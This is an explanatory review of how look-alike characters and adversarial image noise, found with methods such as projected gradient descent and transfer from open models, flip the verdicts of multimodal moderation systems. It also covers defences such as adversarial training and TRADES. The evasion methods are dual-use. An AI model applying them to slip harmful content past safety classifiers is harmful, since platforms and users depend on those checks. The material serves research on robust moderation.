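# How altered characters and image noise change the harmfulness judgments of multimodal moderation systems

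## How automated systems judge whether an image and its text are harmful

Social networks, app makers and image-generator companies use software to decide which pictures and messages to show. People post too much for staff to inspect every item, so a program called a moderator labels each one harmful or harmless. A moderator may be a small classifier for one kind of content or a vision-language model (VLM), a much larger model that takes images and text together and returns text, a score or a label.

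Besides making ordinary mistakes, automated moderation systems can reverse their label for a post after a change that doesn't affect how people understand it. For example, someone might replace a few letters of a caption with look-alike characters from another alphabet, or shift an image's pixel values by amounts too small to notice. A change that leaves the meaning the same for people is called a perturbation. Some perturbations are random noise, while adversarial perturbations are chosen to make a model err.

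### One post, from upload to verdict

In *The Hateful Memes Challenge*, Kiela, Firooz and colleagues (2020) used a photograph of a skunk with the words "love the way you smell today" printed across it as a stand-in for real hate speech, which they thought it distasteful to print. The post is merely mean, but it would break the rules of a hypothetical platform that bans mean posts.

The picture goes to an image encoder, a neural network that turns pixels into a list of numbers called an embedding. Many moderation systems use the encoder from CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained on 400 million pairs of images and texts so that a picture and its caption get similar embeddings. In the classifier for Nepali memes in *MEME-Fusion@CHiPSAL 2026* (2026), CLIP reduces the 150,528 values in a colour picture of 224 × 224 pixels to 512 numbers, and the later steps use only those numbers.

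A moderation system can get the words in several ways. If the user typed them into a caption field, the platform already has the characters. If they are part of the picture, as on the skunk, an optical character recognition (OCR) program can convert them to characters, or a VLM can read them directly from the pixels. Kiela and colleagues supply the text with each meme, so OCR errors don't affect their test. *Detecting and Mitigating Hateful Content in Multimodal Memes with Vision-Language Models* (Van and Wu, 2025) tests VLMs both with and without OCR text. The difference matters to an attacker because an odd character typed into a caption reaches the model intact, but if it is drawn in the picture, the OCR program or the VLM has to recognize it by its shape.

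A tokeniser then splits the character string into units from a fixed vocabulary and replaces each unit with its number. A text encoder turns that sequence into a second embedding, 1,024 numbers long in the Nepali system.

The next step, fusion, combines the picture and the words. *GatedCLIP* (Guo, Zhang and Zeng, 2026) compares two ways to do this. The simpler one averages the two embeddings, (v_image + v_text)/2, which gives picture and words equal weight in every post. The paper's own method computes a gate g between 0 and 1 from both embeddings and forms g · h_image + (1 − g) · h_text, where each h is a shortened embedding. After training, g averaged 0.68 on memes whose hate was mainly in the picture and 0.35 on memes whose hate was mainly in the words.

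A last layer turns the fused numbers into a score. A VLM can get there without a separate fusion step. Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues (2026), in *Shieldstral*, put an instruction, a yes/no question and the post into one prompt. The model processes it in a single pass and produces a raw value for each of two possible answers, z_yes and z_no. The score is

s = exp(z_yes) / (exp(z_yes) + exp(z_no)).

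Suppose the skunk post gets z_yes = 1.2 and z_no = 0.8. Then s is 0.60, which is above Shieldstral's threshold of 0.5, so the moderator flags the post. The score depends only on the difference z_yes − z_no, which is 0.4 here. A perturbation that changed the difference to −0.1 would lower s to 0.475, and the post would pass.

Operators set different thresholds. *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2026) reports results for NudeNet, an open-source nudity detector, at a threshold of 0.8 because lower thresholds produce many false alarms. *Robust and Generalizable Safety Steering for Text-to-Image Diffusion Transformers* (2026) keeps NudeNet detections that score 0.6 or higher. At a threshold of 0.8, the skunk post would have passed without any tampering.

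The system then uses the score to choose an action. *KidsNanny* (Panchal, Talsaniya and colleagues, 2026) describes a commercial child-safety system that recommends blocking an item, reviewing it, or showing it with a warning. When review is an option, a perturbation may only send a post to a human reviewer.

### Why a meme needs both channels

A meme can be insulting even when its image and text are each harmless. A sentence praising someone's smell is an insult over a picture of a skunk but a compliment over a picture of roses. If the caption on the skunk picture is instead "skunks have a very particular smell", the meme is just a remark about skunks. Kiela and colleagues call such harmless variants benign confounders and built them into a dataset of 10,000 memes. A text-only classifier receives the same sentence for the skunk and rose versions, so it must give both the same label and get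 one wrong. An image-only classifier likewise mislabels one of the two skunk memes.

Their results support this, though less clearly than the argument would suggest. They measured AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen hateful meme gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one; guessing gives 0.5. On the test set, a basic image-only model reached 0.54 and a text-only model 0.69. Averaging the scores of an image model and a text model also gave 0.69, so adding the picture this way barely helped. The best model, which combines image and word features inside the network, reached 0.75, with an accuracy of 69%. Trained human annotators reached an accuracy of 84.7%.

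Progress since then has been uneven. Guo and colleagues report 0.66 for their gate, well above the 0.49 for plain averaging but barely above the 0.65 that the text-only model of 2020 had already reached on the validation data. They also used the validation score to decide when to stop training, so 0.66 is probably slightly too high. But they trained only 350,000 parameters and left CLIP unchanged, and they note that the winner of the original competition exceeded 0.80 with a heavier system.

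It is unclear how much of the hate in this dataset depends on the combination of image and text. Kiela and colleagues built the test set so that 40% of all memes are hateful only in combination and 10% are hateful through the image or the text alone. In *Labels or Input?*, Singh, Jaidka and Mukerjee (2025) asked a language model which part of each meme carried the hate, and found that most hateful memes pair a harmless image with a hateful caption. The training data may have a different mix from the test data, and a language model may well attribute an insult to the caption alone when it also depends on the image. If Singh, Jaidka and Mukerjee are right, though, training on these memes would encourage classifiers to rely on the text, which would make them most vulnerable to changes in it.

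### Three designs in current use

**Image-only classifiers** are the oldest and cheapest design. *InGuard* (2026) lists four as widely deployed: the safety checker of the image generator Stable Diffusion, NudeNet, a CLIP-based filter from the dataset maker LAION, and Q16, which compares an image's CLIP embedding with learned embeddings for acceptable and unacceptable content. Panchal and colleagues add newer classifiers from Freepik and Falconsai. In their test on 1,054 images from a benchmark's sexual-content category, 91% of the images that Falconsai's classifier flagged were unsafe, but it missed more than 59% of the unsafe images. Panchal and colleagues were testing rivals of their own product, and nobody has independently verified the figures. None of these classifiers accepts text as input, so they judge a post's image without its typed caption.

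The skunk post above passed through a **two-encoder classifier**. GatedCLIP and the Nepali system use this design, and *SZED at ArGuard Shared Tasks* (2026) describes another example for Arabic memes, which joins CLIP to MARBERTv2, an Arabic text encoder. Most of both encoders stayed frozen, and under 9% of the parameters were trained. Freezing most of the encoders is common because meme datasets are small. As a result, many moderation systems share nearly the same image encoder, and a weakness in it may affect all of them.

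Most recent work has focused on **VLMs prompted with a written policy**. *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (Singh, Doshi and colleagues, 2026) presents a four-billion-parameter model from NVIDIA that takes text, an optional image, an optional chatbot reply and a policy in free text. Other models in this group are Shieldstral, which has three billion parameters, and Llama Guard 4, a safety classifier from Meta that accepts mixed text-and-image prompts, according to *GuardReasoner-Omni* (2026). An operator can also prompt a general model instead of a specialised one, as Van and Wu did with GPT-4o. When they asked only whether a particular hateful meme was hateful, GPT-4o called it lighthearted. Results across the dataset were better with a prompt that defined hate and told the model to consider image and text together.

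The correct label for an image depends on the moderation policy. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026) shows a moderator passing an image under a policy that permits its content, whereas a fixed classifier could not adjust to the policy. Models follow such policies imperfectly. When the SingGuard Team at Ant Group changed the rules at run time in *SingGuard* (2026), their model gave the right verdict in 74% of cases, compared with 65% for a general model.

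A VLM that accepts both an image and text can still miss the skunk post. *ShieldGemma 2* (ShieldGemma Team, Google, 2025) states that harm arising from an image together with its overlaid text is outside the scope of its model, which takes an image and a policy as input. One of Shieldstral's training templates counts a post with an image and text as unsafe if either part is unsafe. Taken literally, that rule would clear the skunk post, because neither part is unsafe alone. SingGuard's training data, by contrast, includes pairs whose parts are harmless separately but unsafe together.

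### What counts as a flip

A flip is a change in the moderator's decision caused by a perturbation, with the policy, the threshold and the meaning of the content held fixed. Swapping the skunk for roses also changes the decision, but this benign confounder is not a perturbation because it changes the meaning, so the decision should change.

Altered characters or image noise can flip a moderator's judgment so that harmful content passes or harmless content gets blocked. Chi, Karn and colleagues (2024), in *Llama Guard 3 Vision*, attacked an earlier Meta moderator only to get harmful content through, and remarked in a footnote that the reverse does not seem a useful goal. That is reasonable for a chatbot's moderator, since few users want their own harmless questions refused. It is less obvious on a platform where people repost one another's pictures, and harmless posts can also be blocked by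 accident when someone writes in decorative letters.

An attacker's options depend on their access to the model. With white-box access, the attacker has the model's weights and can compute gradients, which show how each pixel value affects the score. Projected gradient descent (PGD), the standard method for finding damaging pixel changes, uses these gradients. With black-box access, the attacker can only submit content and observe the result, which may be a score or only whether the post stays up. An attacker can also use transfer, which means making the perturbation against an open model and reusing it against a closed one. NVIDIA and Google publish the weights of their moderation models, so white-box access is the realistic assumption for a company that runs one of them unmodified. Closed models are harder to attack, but also harder to test. *UnsafeBench* (Qu, Shen and colleagues, 2024)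 left GPT-4V out of its robustness experiments because OpenAI does not expose the model's gradients, so its results do not show whether GPT-4V is robust.

Related research uses altered images to make chat models write harmful text. Much of the mathematics is the same, but attacks on moderators aim to change a judgment about content that already exists. An attack on a yes/no moderator only has to change one word of its output, whereas an attack on a chat model has to make it produce the harmful answer. Success rates from that research therefore do not apply to moderators.

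### The measures

Suppose a moderator judges 100 posts, 40 harmful and 60 harmless, and gets 84 right. An attacker then perturbs only those 84.

| | Flagged before | Passed before | Flagged after | Passed after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful (40) | 30 | 10 | 12 | 28 |
| Harmless (60) | 6 | 54 | 9 | 51 |

The miss rate is the share of harmful posts that the moderator lets through. In this example, it rises from 25% (10 of 40) before the attack to 70% (28 of 40) after it. Many papers instead report recall, which is 100% minus the miss rate. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless posts that the moderator flags, and it rises from 10% (6 of 60) to 15%.

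A classifier's miss rate and false-positive rate need to be read together. On hateful images, Qu and colleagues found that Q16 missed 31% and wrongly flagged 17% of the harmless ones, while GPT-4V missed 14% and wrongly flagged 43%. Panchal and colleagues report a perfect detection rate, 25 out of 25, on images whose danger lies in the text. Their precision, the share of flagged images that really are harmful, was 76%, which implies 8 false positives among the 19 harmless images, a rate of 42%.

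F1 combines both kinds of error. For the harmful class, it is twice the number of harmful posts caught, divided by that doubled number plus all the errors, which gives 60 / (60 + 6 + 10) = 0.79 before the attack. For the harmless class, it is 108 / (108 + 16) = 0.87. Macro-F1 is the plain average of the two, 0.83, so a small class counts as much as a large one. The score also depends on which classes are included. *SZED at ArGuard Shared Tasks* averages over the 10 categories that occur in the data and leaves out 5 empty ones; counting those as zeros would turn a score of 0.60 into 0.40.

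F1 also depends on how common harmful posts are. If the miss rate stays at 25% and the false-positive rate at 10%, but only 100 of 10,000 posts are harmful, the moderator catches 75 of them and wrongly flags 990 harmless posts. F1 for the harmful class then falls from 0.79 to 0.13. An F1 score from a test set in which nearly half the items are harmful is therefore a poor guide to performance on a platform where hardly any are.

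Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that a model still classifies correctly after perturbation, and it depends on which inputs are counted. Qu and colleagues perturb only the images that a classifier originally got right. By their rule, the moderator in the table still classifies 63 of 84 posts correctly, so its robust accuracy is 75% and the attack success rate is 25%. Dividing by all 100 posts instead gives a robust accuracy of 63%. Chi and colleagues count only harmful content, including what the model missed before the attack, which gives the 70% miss rate. The 75% figure makes the same attack look mildest and obscures the fact that 18 of the 30 harmful posts the moderator had caught now get through.

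## Why a small change to the pixels can reverse a decision

A colour picture of 224 × 224 pixels reaches the image encoder as 150,528 numbers, and an attacker can change every one of them. Each change may be too small to notice, but their effects on the score add up. The total effect is easy to calculate for a moderator that computes its score only by addition.

### A linear moderator

Suppose a moderator multiplies each pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1, by a weight of either +0.001 or −0.001 and adds up the products to get a harmfulness score. The score works like z_yes − z_no in Shieldstral. The formula 1 / (1 + exp(−score)) turns it into the probability that the post is harmful, so a score above 0 means the post is more likely harmful than harmless. A harmful post scores 2.0, which corresponds to a probability of 0.88.

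The attacker works within a budget, ε, which is the most that any pixel value may change. A common choice is 8/255. Image files usually store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so this budget allows eight steps up or down, about 3% of the full range. To lower the score as far as possible, the attacker reduces every value that has a positive weight by the full budget and raises every value that has a negative weight. Each change lowers the score by only 0.00003, but together they lower it by

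150,528 × 0.001 × 8/255 ≈ 4.72.

The score falls from 2.0 to −2.72 and the probability from 0.88 to 0.06. Half the budget would have been enough to reverse the decision at a threshold of 0.5. At the threshold of 0.8 that some operators use for NudeNet, a budget of 2/255 would be enough.

If each value instead goes up or down by 8/255 at random, most of the effects cancel, and the total shift has a standard deviation of √150,528 × 0.001 × 8/255, or about 0.012. The probability stays at 0.88, because reversing the decision would take a shift of more than 160 standard deviations. The two altered pictures differ from the original by the same amount at every pixel, and only the pattern of increases and decreases is different.

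This calculation ignores clipping. Pixel values cannot go above 255 or below 0, so some of the changes would be impossible in a picture with pure white or pure black areas. Even if clipping cancelled half of the changes, the score would still drop by 2.36 and end up below zero.

The argument comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014). With n inputs and an average weight size of m, the aligned shift is ε·m·n, which grows in proportion to n. The typical shift from random noise grows only with the square root of n. With equal weights, the aligned shift is therefore √n times as large as the typical random one, or 388 times for the picture above and 55 times for a picture of 32 × 32 pixels.

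Near any given picture, a real moderator's gradient acts like a set of pixel weights, though these weights vary from picture to picture. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that this approximation works well because engineers build neural networks largely from linear pieces, which are easier to train. Their fast gradient sign method takes one step of size ε along the sign of the gradient. On handwritten digits with a budget of 0.25, it gave a deep network an error rate of 89.4%. That is a large budget, but the digits are nearly black and white and people could still read them. On a photograph, a change of about one storage step per value changed the answer of GoogLeNet, a well-known image classifier of the time.

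The figure of 4.72 doesn't apply to such networks, since the gradient changes as the picture changes, but small aligned changes still add up while random ones mostly cancel. This is also why training on random noise prepares a network poorly for an attack. When Goodfellow and colleagues trained the digit network with random noise added to the images, it still got 86% to 90% of the adversarial images wrong. Training on adversarial images lowered the error to 17.9%.

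### How PGD searches

Since the gradient changes along the way, an attacker does better to take several small steps and recompute it after each one. This is projected gradient descent (PGD). Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write the step as

x_{t+1} = Π( x_t + α · sign(∇_x L(θ, x_t, y)) ).

Here x_t is the picture after t steps, y is its correct label, and θ stands for the model's weights, which the attacker does not change. L is the loss, a number that is large when the model gives the correct label a low probability. It is usually cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of that probability. For the harmful post above, the loss is 0.13 before the attack and 2.79 after it. The symbol ∇_x L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. Taking its sign keeps only the direction for each pixel, and α sets how far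 every value moves in one step. Because the step increases the loss, it moves the model's judgment of a harmful post towards "harmless" and of a harmless post towards "harmful".

Π is the projection, which moves any value outside the budget back to the nearest allowed value. In practice it also clips values to between 0 and 1. For example, a pixel value might be stored as 100, with a budget of 8 and a step of 2. If the gradient keeps pointing up, the first four steps take the value to 102, 104, 106 and 108. The fifth would take it to 110, but the projection returns it to 108. If the gradient instead reverses after the third step, the fourth step takes the value back to 104. With the linear moderator the gradient never reverses, so a single step of the full budget is the best possible attack.

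In deep networks, the extra steps make an attack more effective. Mądry and colleagues trained a classifier for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, to resist attacks, then attacked it. Its accuracy was 56.1% after one step of the full budget, 8/255, and 45.8% after 20 smaller steps.

PGD can also stop at a perturbation that produces a higher loss than its neighbours but not the highest loss within the budget. To see how much this matters, Mądry and colleagues started the search from 100,000 random points around each of several pictures. The searches ended at very different perturbations, but with nearly the same loss. The team conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would do much better than PGD.

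Later results partly support this. The code page of Zhang, Yu and colleagues keeps a public record of attacks on one of their CIFAR-10 models. Increasing the number of PGD steps from 20 to 1,000 lowered the model's accuracy only from 56.61% to 56.43%, but by the end of 2020 other people's attacks had lowered it to 52.92%. The most effective of these was also a variant of PGD. A weak attack can mislead far more. For example, an older method on the same list left the accuracy at 81.58%. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, describe measured robust accuracy as an upper bound because a stronger attack may always turn up.

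The budget is a crude measure of whether two images look the same to people. Shifting a whole photograph sideways by one pixel can change values along a sharp edge by far more than 8/255, although nobody would notice. A model that resists every perturbation within the budget could still fail on the shifted picture.

### Training against the search

PGD searches for a damaging perturbation without changing the model. Adversarial training and TRADES are methods for training a model, and both usually run PGD inside the training loop. Papers sometimes list PGD and TRADES together as if they were the same kind of method, which makes it hard to tell whether a result concerns an attack or a defence.

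Ordinary training looks for weights that make the average loss on unaltered pictures small. Mądry and colleagues replace that loss with the worst one the attacker can cause:

min_θ E_(x,y) [ max_{δ ∈ S} L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

S is the set of all perturbations δ within the budget. The maximum inside the brackets is the attacker's problem, which PGD solves approximately. E is the average over pictures and their labels, and the outer minimum is the trainer's problem. In practice, the trainer takes a batch of pictures, runs PGD on each against the current weights, and adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the perturbed pictures, with their correct labels. The next batch needs a new search because the old perturbations may no longer be the most damaging. These repeated searches slow training down. Adversarial training typically takes more than ten times as long as ordinary training, according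 to Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*.

It isn't obvious that this procedure should work, since the perturbation depends on the weights but the update treats it as fixed. Danskin's theorem shows that, for a smooth function and an exact maximum, the gradient at the worst perturbation is a valid direction for reducing the worst-case loss. Neither condition holds for a neural network with an approximate search, so Mądry and colleagues relied on experiments, in which the adversarial loss fell steadily during training.

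If the worst-case loss is small, no perturbation within the budget can fool the model. PGD can't establish that the loss is small, because it can miss perturbations that would raise it. The formula also doesn't cover perturbations larger than the budget. On handwritten digits, accuracy dropped sharply soon after the attack exceeded the budget used in training.

The quality of the inner search also matters. Networks trained only on one-step perturbations with a large budget learned to handle those perturbations but showed no resistance to PGD. Network size also mattered. When Mądry and colleagues trained very small networks against PGD, the networks gave every picture the same label, though ordinary training had produced accurate classifiers of the same size. They attributed this to the more complicated decision boundary needed to keep a whole box of nearby pictures on the correct side, rather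 than just the pictures themselves. Their large CIFAR-10 network reached 95.2% accuracy on clean pictures with ordinary training. With adversarial training, it reached 87.3% on clean pictures and 45.8% under attack.

### TRADES and the cost in accuracy

Zhang and colleagues split the errors under attack into two parts. Some pictures get the wrong label even without a perturbation. Others get the correct label, but lie so close to the decision boundary that a perturbation within the budget can push them across. The share of the first kind is the natural error, the share of the second is the boundary error, and the two add up to the robust error. TRADES gives each its own term, so that the trainer can decide how much weight to put on each. In its most common form, the objective is

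min_θ E_(x,y) [ CE(p_θ(x), y) + β · max_{x′} KL( p_θ(x) ‖ p_θ(x′) ) ],

where x′ ranges over all pictures within the budget of x, and p_θ(x) is the list of probabilities that the model assigns to the labels. CE is the cross-entropy on the clean picture. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the prediction for x′ has moved from the prediction for x. It is zero when the two agree.

With two labels, and harmful probabilities p before and q after the perturbation, KL equals p · ln(p/q) + (1 − p) · ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)). For the linear moderator, p is 0.88 and q is 0.06, so KL is 2.10, compared with less than 0.0001 for typical random noise. The clean loss is only 0.13, so with β = 1 nearly all of this post's training loss comes from the change in the prediction under perturbation.

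The original paper uses 1/λ where later work uses β, and allows other loss functions in place of KL. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) uses the KL form with the two predictions in the opposite order. Zhang and colleagues allow either order.

A larger β makes the model more stable and usually less accurate on ordinary pictures. Selected results from Zhang and colleagues show that the effect depends heavily on the task. Attacks on the digit models had a budget of 0.1, and attacks on the CIFAR-10 models had a budget of 0.031, or about 8/255.

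| β | Digits, clean | Digits, attacked | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 99.4% | 91.1% | 91.3% | 26.5% |
| 1 | 99.3% | 94.8% | 87.0% | 44.7% |
| 5 | 99.2% | 95.7% | 81.7% | 50.6% |

On the digits, stability barely reduces clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10, raising β from 0.1 to 1 increases robust accuracy by 18 points and lowers clean accuracy by about 4, while raising it from 1 to 5 increases robust accuracy by 6 points and lowers clean accuracy by about 5. For a moderator, lower clean accuracy would mean more missed posts or more false alarms on unaltered content.

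These robust accuracies are based on every test picture, while Qu and colleagues count only the pictures a model originally got right. The larger model on the public record has a clean accuracy of 84.92%, so their method would raise its accuracy under 20 PGD steps from 56.61% to about 67%.

Zhang and colleagues give a small example to show that accuracy and stability can conflict. Divide a line into strips of width ε and label them alternately positive and negative. A classifier that labels every strip correctly makes no errors on unaltered points, but an attacker can move any point into the next strip, so its robust error (its error rate under attack) is 100%. A classifier that labels every point positive is wrong half the time with or without an attacker, so its robust error is lower. The example is weak evidence about photographs, though, because moving a point into the next strip also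 changes its true label. A perturbation to a moderation system's input leaves the meaning unchanged, so in principle a moderator could be both accurate and stable. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) describe an artificial task in which such a classifier exists, but ordinary training produces an unstable one.

The search inside TRADES works like the PGD attack above, except that it maximises the KL term. This term compares two of the model's predictions without using the correct label, so a trainer can use unlabelled pictures for it. A "TRADES-style disturbance" is a perturbation found by this search. The search can't start at the original picture, where the KL and its gradient are both zero, so Zhang and colleagues first add a tiny amount of random noise.

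If the model is right about the clean picture, searches with and without the label will often find similar disturbances. On the harmful post with a score of 2.0, both push the score down. When the model is already wrong, they can push the score in opposite directions. Suppose the linear moderator gives another harmful post a probability of 0.2 and lets it through. A PGD attack that uses the label would push the probability lower. The KL search would push it up to 0.97, because that changes the prediction more (a KL of 2.20, against 0.72 for pushing it down), and the moderator would catch the post. A robustness test that uses TRADES-style disturbances can therefore correct some of the moderator's mistakes, and its miss rate isn't comparable with one from a label-based attack.

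### Why these perturbations exist, and why some of them transfer

PGD can find damaging perturbations even if no one knows why they exist. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) states that there is "no widely accepted explanation". The reason matters because the proposed explanations lead to different expectations about transfer from an open model to a closed one.

Goodfellow and colleagues proposed **local linearity** as the explanation. If a network is close to linear around a picture, the direction of a perturbation matters much more than the exact point where it ends. Models trained for the same task tend to learn similar weights, so a direction that damages one should damage the others and cause the same mistake. Goodfellow and colleagues perturbed digits to fool a deep network, then showed them to a plain linear classifier. When both were wrong, they chose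 the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time. A radial basis function network, which responds only near points it has learned, agreed with the deep network in 54.3% of such cases. The gap fits the linear explanation. But random choice among nine wrong digits would produce agreement only 11% of the time, so either this network is also partly linear, as Goodfellow and colleagues think, or the agreement has another cause.

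*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the assumption directly. The networks it studied consist of many linear pieces, and the paper traced which pieces a straight line from a picture to its perturbed version passes through. The two ends lay on different pieces, and the line crossed more pieces in the gradient-sign direction than in a random one. The paper concludes that this falsifies the basis of the linear explanation. The result rules out the strict version, in which the network is exactly linear between the two pictures. A weaker version is still possible, because a score can fall steadily across many pieces with different slopes, and the worked example needs little more than such a steady fall.

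Ilyas and colleagues attribute these reversals to **predictive features that people do not use**. They define a feature as any function of the pixels, and call it useful if it correlates with the correct label. A useful feature is non-robust if an attacker can remove or reverse that correlation within the perturbation budget. Ordinary training rewards a model for using any useful feature, whether or not people can see it. If they are right, an adversarial perturbation is real evidence for the wrong label, in a form that people overlook.

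Their main experiment tests this with deliberately wrong labels. They took a training picture, chose another class at random, and perturbed the picture slightly until a standard model assigned it to that class. Then they relabelled the picture with the new class, so a picture that still looked like a dog to a person might be labelled "cat". They trained a new model only on these pictures and tested it on ordinary ones with correct labels. On CIFAR-10, where guessing gives 10% accuracy, the new model reached 63.3%, compared with 95.3% after normal training. The perturbations therefore contained patterns that help classify ordinary pictures, and were not just meaningless quirks of the first model.

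Ilyas and colleagues cite work by Gabriel Goh that attributes a small part of the new model's accuracy to traces of ordinary visible features in the perturbations. They also ran a stricter version in which every class received one fixed wrong label, so that relying on visible features would lead the model to wrong answers. Accuracy fell to 43.7%, still far above guessing.

If this account is right, perturbations should transfer between models that pick up the same hidden features. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the relabelled pictures from one original model. The designs that learned most from these pictures were also fooled most often by the original model's perturbations. Five designs are not many, but work they cite by Preetum Nakkiran supports the prediction. Nakkiran built perturbations that do not transfer and found that a model could not learn a good classifier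 from them. So some adversarial perturbations don't involve useful features, and Ilyas and colleagues accept that their explanation is not the only one.

*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that the hidden features rely on the same underlying patterns as the robust ones. If so, a model may be responding to a faint trace of something people would recognise if it were stronger.

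Explanations based on **high-dimensional geometry** focus on how many ways a model can go wrong rather than on what it has learned. Salvatore and colleagues estimated how many independent directions are spanned by the set of all pictures that a network confidently assigns to a class. The estimate was about 20 for real photographs of one class, but more than 135,000 for CLIP's image encoder, which has the same 150,528 inputs as in the worked example. A caption of random letters gave the same result as "a photo of a bedroom". To make the pictures for the CLIP estimate, they started with random noise and adjusted it until its similarity to the caption reached 0.6. Real photographs usually score about 0.3 against a simple caption, so CLIP can rate adjusted noise as a better match for "a photo of a bedroom" than a typical photograph of a bedroom.

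If such a set extends in nearly every direction, almost any picture lies close to it. Salvatore and colleagues calculated this distance for a simplified set, an ellipsoid in the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 picture. The expected squared distance from a random point to the ellipsoid fell from about 500 when the ellipsoid had few dimensions to about 50 when it filled every dimension. Across 18 real networks, robust accuracy was higher where the sets had fewer dimensions. That correlation fits the theory, but it would also appear if adversarial training improved robustness in some other way and reduced the sets' dimensions as a side effect.

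In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples*, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) also found that adversarial examples become easier to construct as the number of inputs grows. They leave open whether the cause is geometry or the design of the networks. The linear example suggests the same trend, so it can't show which explanation is right.

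Geometry implies that every model has some damaging perturbation near every picture, but not that two models share one. Transfer of a perturbation from one model to another therefore needs a further explanation, such as similar training data.

**Overlapping features** are one possible reason. In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) start from the observation that networks represent more concepts than they have dimensions. The directions for different concepts therefore overlap (called superposition), so pushing along one concept also moves others. The researchers controlled this overlap in small artificial networks. Networks with enough room to keep every class separate produced no adversarial examples in 1,000 attempts. When networks did have overlap, an attack's transfer from one to another depended on whether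 the two had arranged their concepts alike. Arrangements varied when the inputs were unrelated, and 5% of attacks transferred, compared with 98% when strongly correlated inputs led to nearly identical arrangements.

The evidence from image classifiers is weaker. Stevinson and colleagues compared how a perturbation affects the different classes with what the overlap predicts. On CIFAR-10, the correlation was 0.89 when they squeezed the ten classes into two dimensions, but only 0.16 with ten dimensions. Overlap is enough to cause the weakness, but it may not be the main cause in an ordinary classifier. Stevinson and colleagues regard the explanations as complementary, which seems the most reasonable reading. Linearity describes how small changes accumulate, while hidden features and overlap help explain which changes work and which models are vulnerable to the same ones.

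Transfer is therefore most likely between moderation systems that have learned similar representations, especially if they share a frozen image encoder. Even then, a perturbation that greatly distorts the encoder's output may reverse the decisions of only some systems, since their later layers use that output differently. Adversarial training can also weaken transfer. The CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues trained this way classified 87.3% of clean images correctly, and 86.0% of images with perturbations made against an ordinarily trained copy. Its accuracy fell to 64.2% when the perturbations were made against a second adversarially trained copy.

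Altered images appear to transfer less well between large VLMs. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) cites earlier studies in which images altered to make one VLM produce harmful text did not work on others, although the paper's own altered text prompts often did transfer. The image attacks targeted chat answers rather than yes/no judgments, so these results don't rule out transfer between moderators.

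## Why look-alike characters change what a model reads

Software stores each character as a code, and a tokeniser treats different codes as different inputs even if the characters look identical on a screen. Swapping letters in a caption for look-alikes can therefore change the model's input a great deal while the caption looks the same to readers. Text can't be changed in steps as small as those in an image, where moving a pixel value from 100 to 101 gives the model only a slightly different number.

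### One letter in "parrot"

Unicode gives each character its own code. The Latin letter a is U+0061 and the Cyrillic letter а is U+0430. In UTF-8, the usual way of storing text on the web, the Latin letter takes one byte and the Cyrillic letter takes two. The table shows what happens when someone types the Cyrillic letter instead of the Latin one in "parrot", with the bytes in base 16.

| | With Latin a | With Cyrillic а |
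|---|---|---|
| Screen | parrot | pаrrot |
| Bytes | 70 61 72 72 6F 74 | 70 D0 B0 72 72 6F 74 |
| Tokeniser that uses single bytes | 6 units | 7 units |
| Subword tokeniser | one token, if the vocabulary contains the word | smaller pieces, or a token for unknown words |

Many fonts draw a look-alike character and the letter it replaces with the same outline. The substitution also works outside the laboratory. *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* (2026) reports that text messages with look-alike or invisible characters arrived intact and looked the same on Android and iOS phones.

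The last row of the table is vague because the split depends on the tokeniser's vocabulary. A subword tokeniser learns its vocabulary from a large body of text. Frequent strings become single tokens, and the tokeniser builds rarer ones from shorter pieces. A token for "parrot" matches only the six Latin letters, so it no longer applies when a look-alike replaces one of them. *Robust Open-Vocabulary Translation from Visual Text Representations* (Salesky, Etter and Post, 2021) gives two similar examples, using a vocabulary of about 5,000 units. "Really" is one token, but it becomes five when the digit 1 replaces the second l. "Language" is also one token, but the misspelling "langauge" is four.

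### How different tokenisers handle an odd character

Commercial models differ in so many ways that comparing them reveals little about their tokenisers. For *TokSuite*, Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2025) therefore trained 14 language models with the same design, starting values and sources of training text, but different tokenisers. These tokenisers handle characters missing from their vocabularies in several ways.

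The tokeniser of mBERT, a multilingual model from Google, can replace a whole word with a token that means "unknown". The model then receives none of the word's letters, and its input is the same for every word replaced this way. This also happens to unaltered text. Altıntaş and colleagues found that mBERT's tokeniser replaced the correctly spelled Turkish word for "the cow's" with the unknown token but split a misspelling of it into ordinary pieces.

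Most newer tokenisers avoid this with byte fallback. Their vocabulary includes all 256 possible bytes, so they can encode any character. Altıntaş and colleagues list 11 of their 14 tokenisers as having byte fallback. The character is preserved, but the model receives an unusual sequence. A multilingual vocabulary may well have a token for Cyrillic а, since the letter is very common in Russian. In that case the token itself isn't rare, but it rarely appears between a Latin p and a Latin r.

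Papers sometimes confuse rare tokens with unknown ones. *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (2026) attributes the errors of a detector based on the language model RoBERTa to look-alike characters turning common tokens into rare or unknown ones. RoBERTa uses byte-level subwords like those of GPT-2, so rare tokens are the more likely explanation.

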